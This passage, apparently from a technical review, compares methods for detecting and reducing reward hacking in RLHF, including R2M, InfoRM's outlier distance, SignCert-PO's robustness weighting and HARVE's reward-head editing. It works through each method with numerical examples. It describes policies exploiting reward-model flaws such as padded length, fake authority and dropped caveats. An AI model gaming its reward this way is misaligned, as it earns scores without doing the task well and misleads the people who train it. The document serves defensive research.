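Further preference training helped slightly in chat but did harm in summarisation, so more data is not a safe default either. The noise test plays the same role as shuffled attribute labels. It kept R2M's structure but removed the information in the hidden states, and R2M then did worse than a frozen reward model, so the hidden states contributed something beyond regularisation.

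R2M's weakness is that it learns from its own rankings. If the reward model already prefers a padded answer, that answer becomes the preferred example in the next update. R2M's policies also moved further from the starting policy than ordinary policies did. Their final win rates were higher, but the researchers did not track an independent gold score during training, so the results don't show when R2M's policies would start to decline.

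Early stopping requires almost no extra resources, and Gao and colleagues found it as effective as a KL penalty. A policy trained with a multi-head reward model should therefore beat the best checkpoint from the ordinary run as well as the last one. If the ordinary run's gold score peaks at 1.0 and ends at 0.6, while the multi-head run's ends at 0.9, the multi-head run has the higher final score, but stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better policy.

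The difficulty is knowing when to stop without a gold score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, offer a possible signal. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short list of numbers, z, and training penalises any information in z that does not help predict preferences. They then measure how unusual a response is compared with the starting policy's responses:

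D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the average of z over the starting policy's responses and Σ is its covariance matrix. If z has two uncorrelated components and a response lies 3 standard deviations from the average on one and 1 on the other, D² is 3² + 1² = 10. Under a normal distribution, only 0.7% of the starting policy's responses would have a D² at least that large. InfoRM flags a response when this percentage is below 1%, and a growing share of flagged responses is a sign to stop training.

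Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers on this measure, while normal responses stayed close to the starting distribution. Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a penalty during reinforcement learning, which improved the policies further. However, a real improvement could also look unusual, and a policy could exploit an error in the reward model while staying close to the starting distribution. InfoRM also learns what is relevant from the preference labels, so it will keep information about length if the labels favour longer responses.

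**Changing the policy update.** Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model alone and give less weight to responses whose rewards are fragile. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the head's weights would have to change to move a response from above the average score for its prompt to below it, or the reverse:

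radius = |score − average score| / ‖h − average h‖

A response that scores 0.2 above average, with a feature vector 4 units from the average, has a radius of 0.05. If the tolerance is 0.02, its update gets a weight of 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6. At a distance of 20 units, the radius would be 0.01 and the weight −1, so the policy would learn to avoid the response.

In gold-model tests on summarisation and general instructions, SignCert-PO had a higher win rate than four other methods in most settings, including an ensemble that penalised disagreement. It needs only one reward model and no extra labels. This makes it a demanding baseline for several heads trained on the same preferences, which also try to detect fragile scores from a single backbone. Neither approach can detect an error that every plausible head would make.

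**Editing the reward head.** Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, correct known errors without any training. They built 1,203 pairs in which a good response competes with a flawed one, for example one that cites a fake authority or drops a necessary caveat. From a small training portion, they took the pairs that a reward model got wrong and calculated the average difference between the two feature vectors for each type of flaw. HARVE then edits the head's weights:

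new w = w − α × (the part of w that lies along these directions)

Suppose w is (1, 0.5) and there is one flaw direction, (0.6, 0.8). Moving a response one unit in that direction originally raises its score by 1. With α = 1, the new weights are (0.4, −0.3) and the same move doesn't change the score. Setting α to 1 gives the same scores as removing the direction from every feature vector, as Fein and colleagues did. With α = 1.25, the weights are (0.25, −0.5) and the move lowers the score by 0.25.

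The researchers chose an α above 1 for all eight reward models they tested, so every edited head penalises what it used to reward. For one 7B model they chose 2.5, which makes the penalty 1.5 times as strong as the original reward. This risks the kind of overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found for length.

Liu and colleagues report that HARVE raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by 21.1 percentage points on average, 13.7 points more than fine-tuning on extra pairs did. Their full results imply larger gains, of about 24 and 17 points. However, accuracy on the other flaws fell slightly in three of the eight models, although they describe an improvement in all eight.

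HARVE is the easiest of these methods to try on an existing reward model, and a developer can also apply it to a multi-head model's preference head. But it requires examples of each flaw in advance, and the researchers did not optimise a policy against any edited model. Optimisation might exploit a different flaw, so HARVE needs the same gold-score test as the extra heads.
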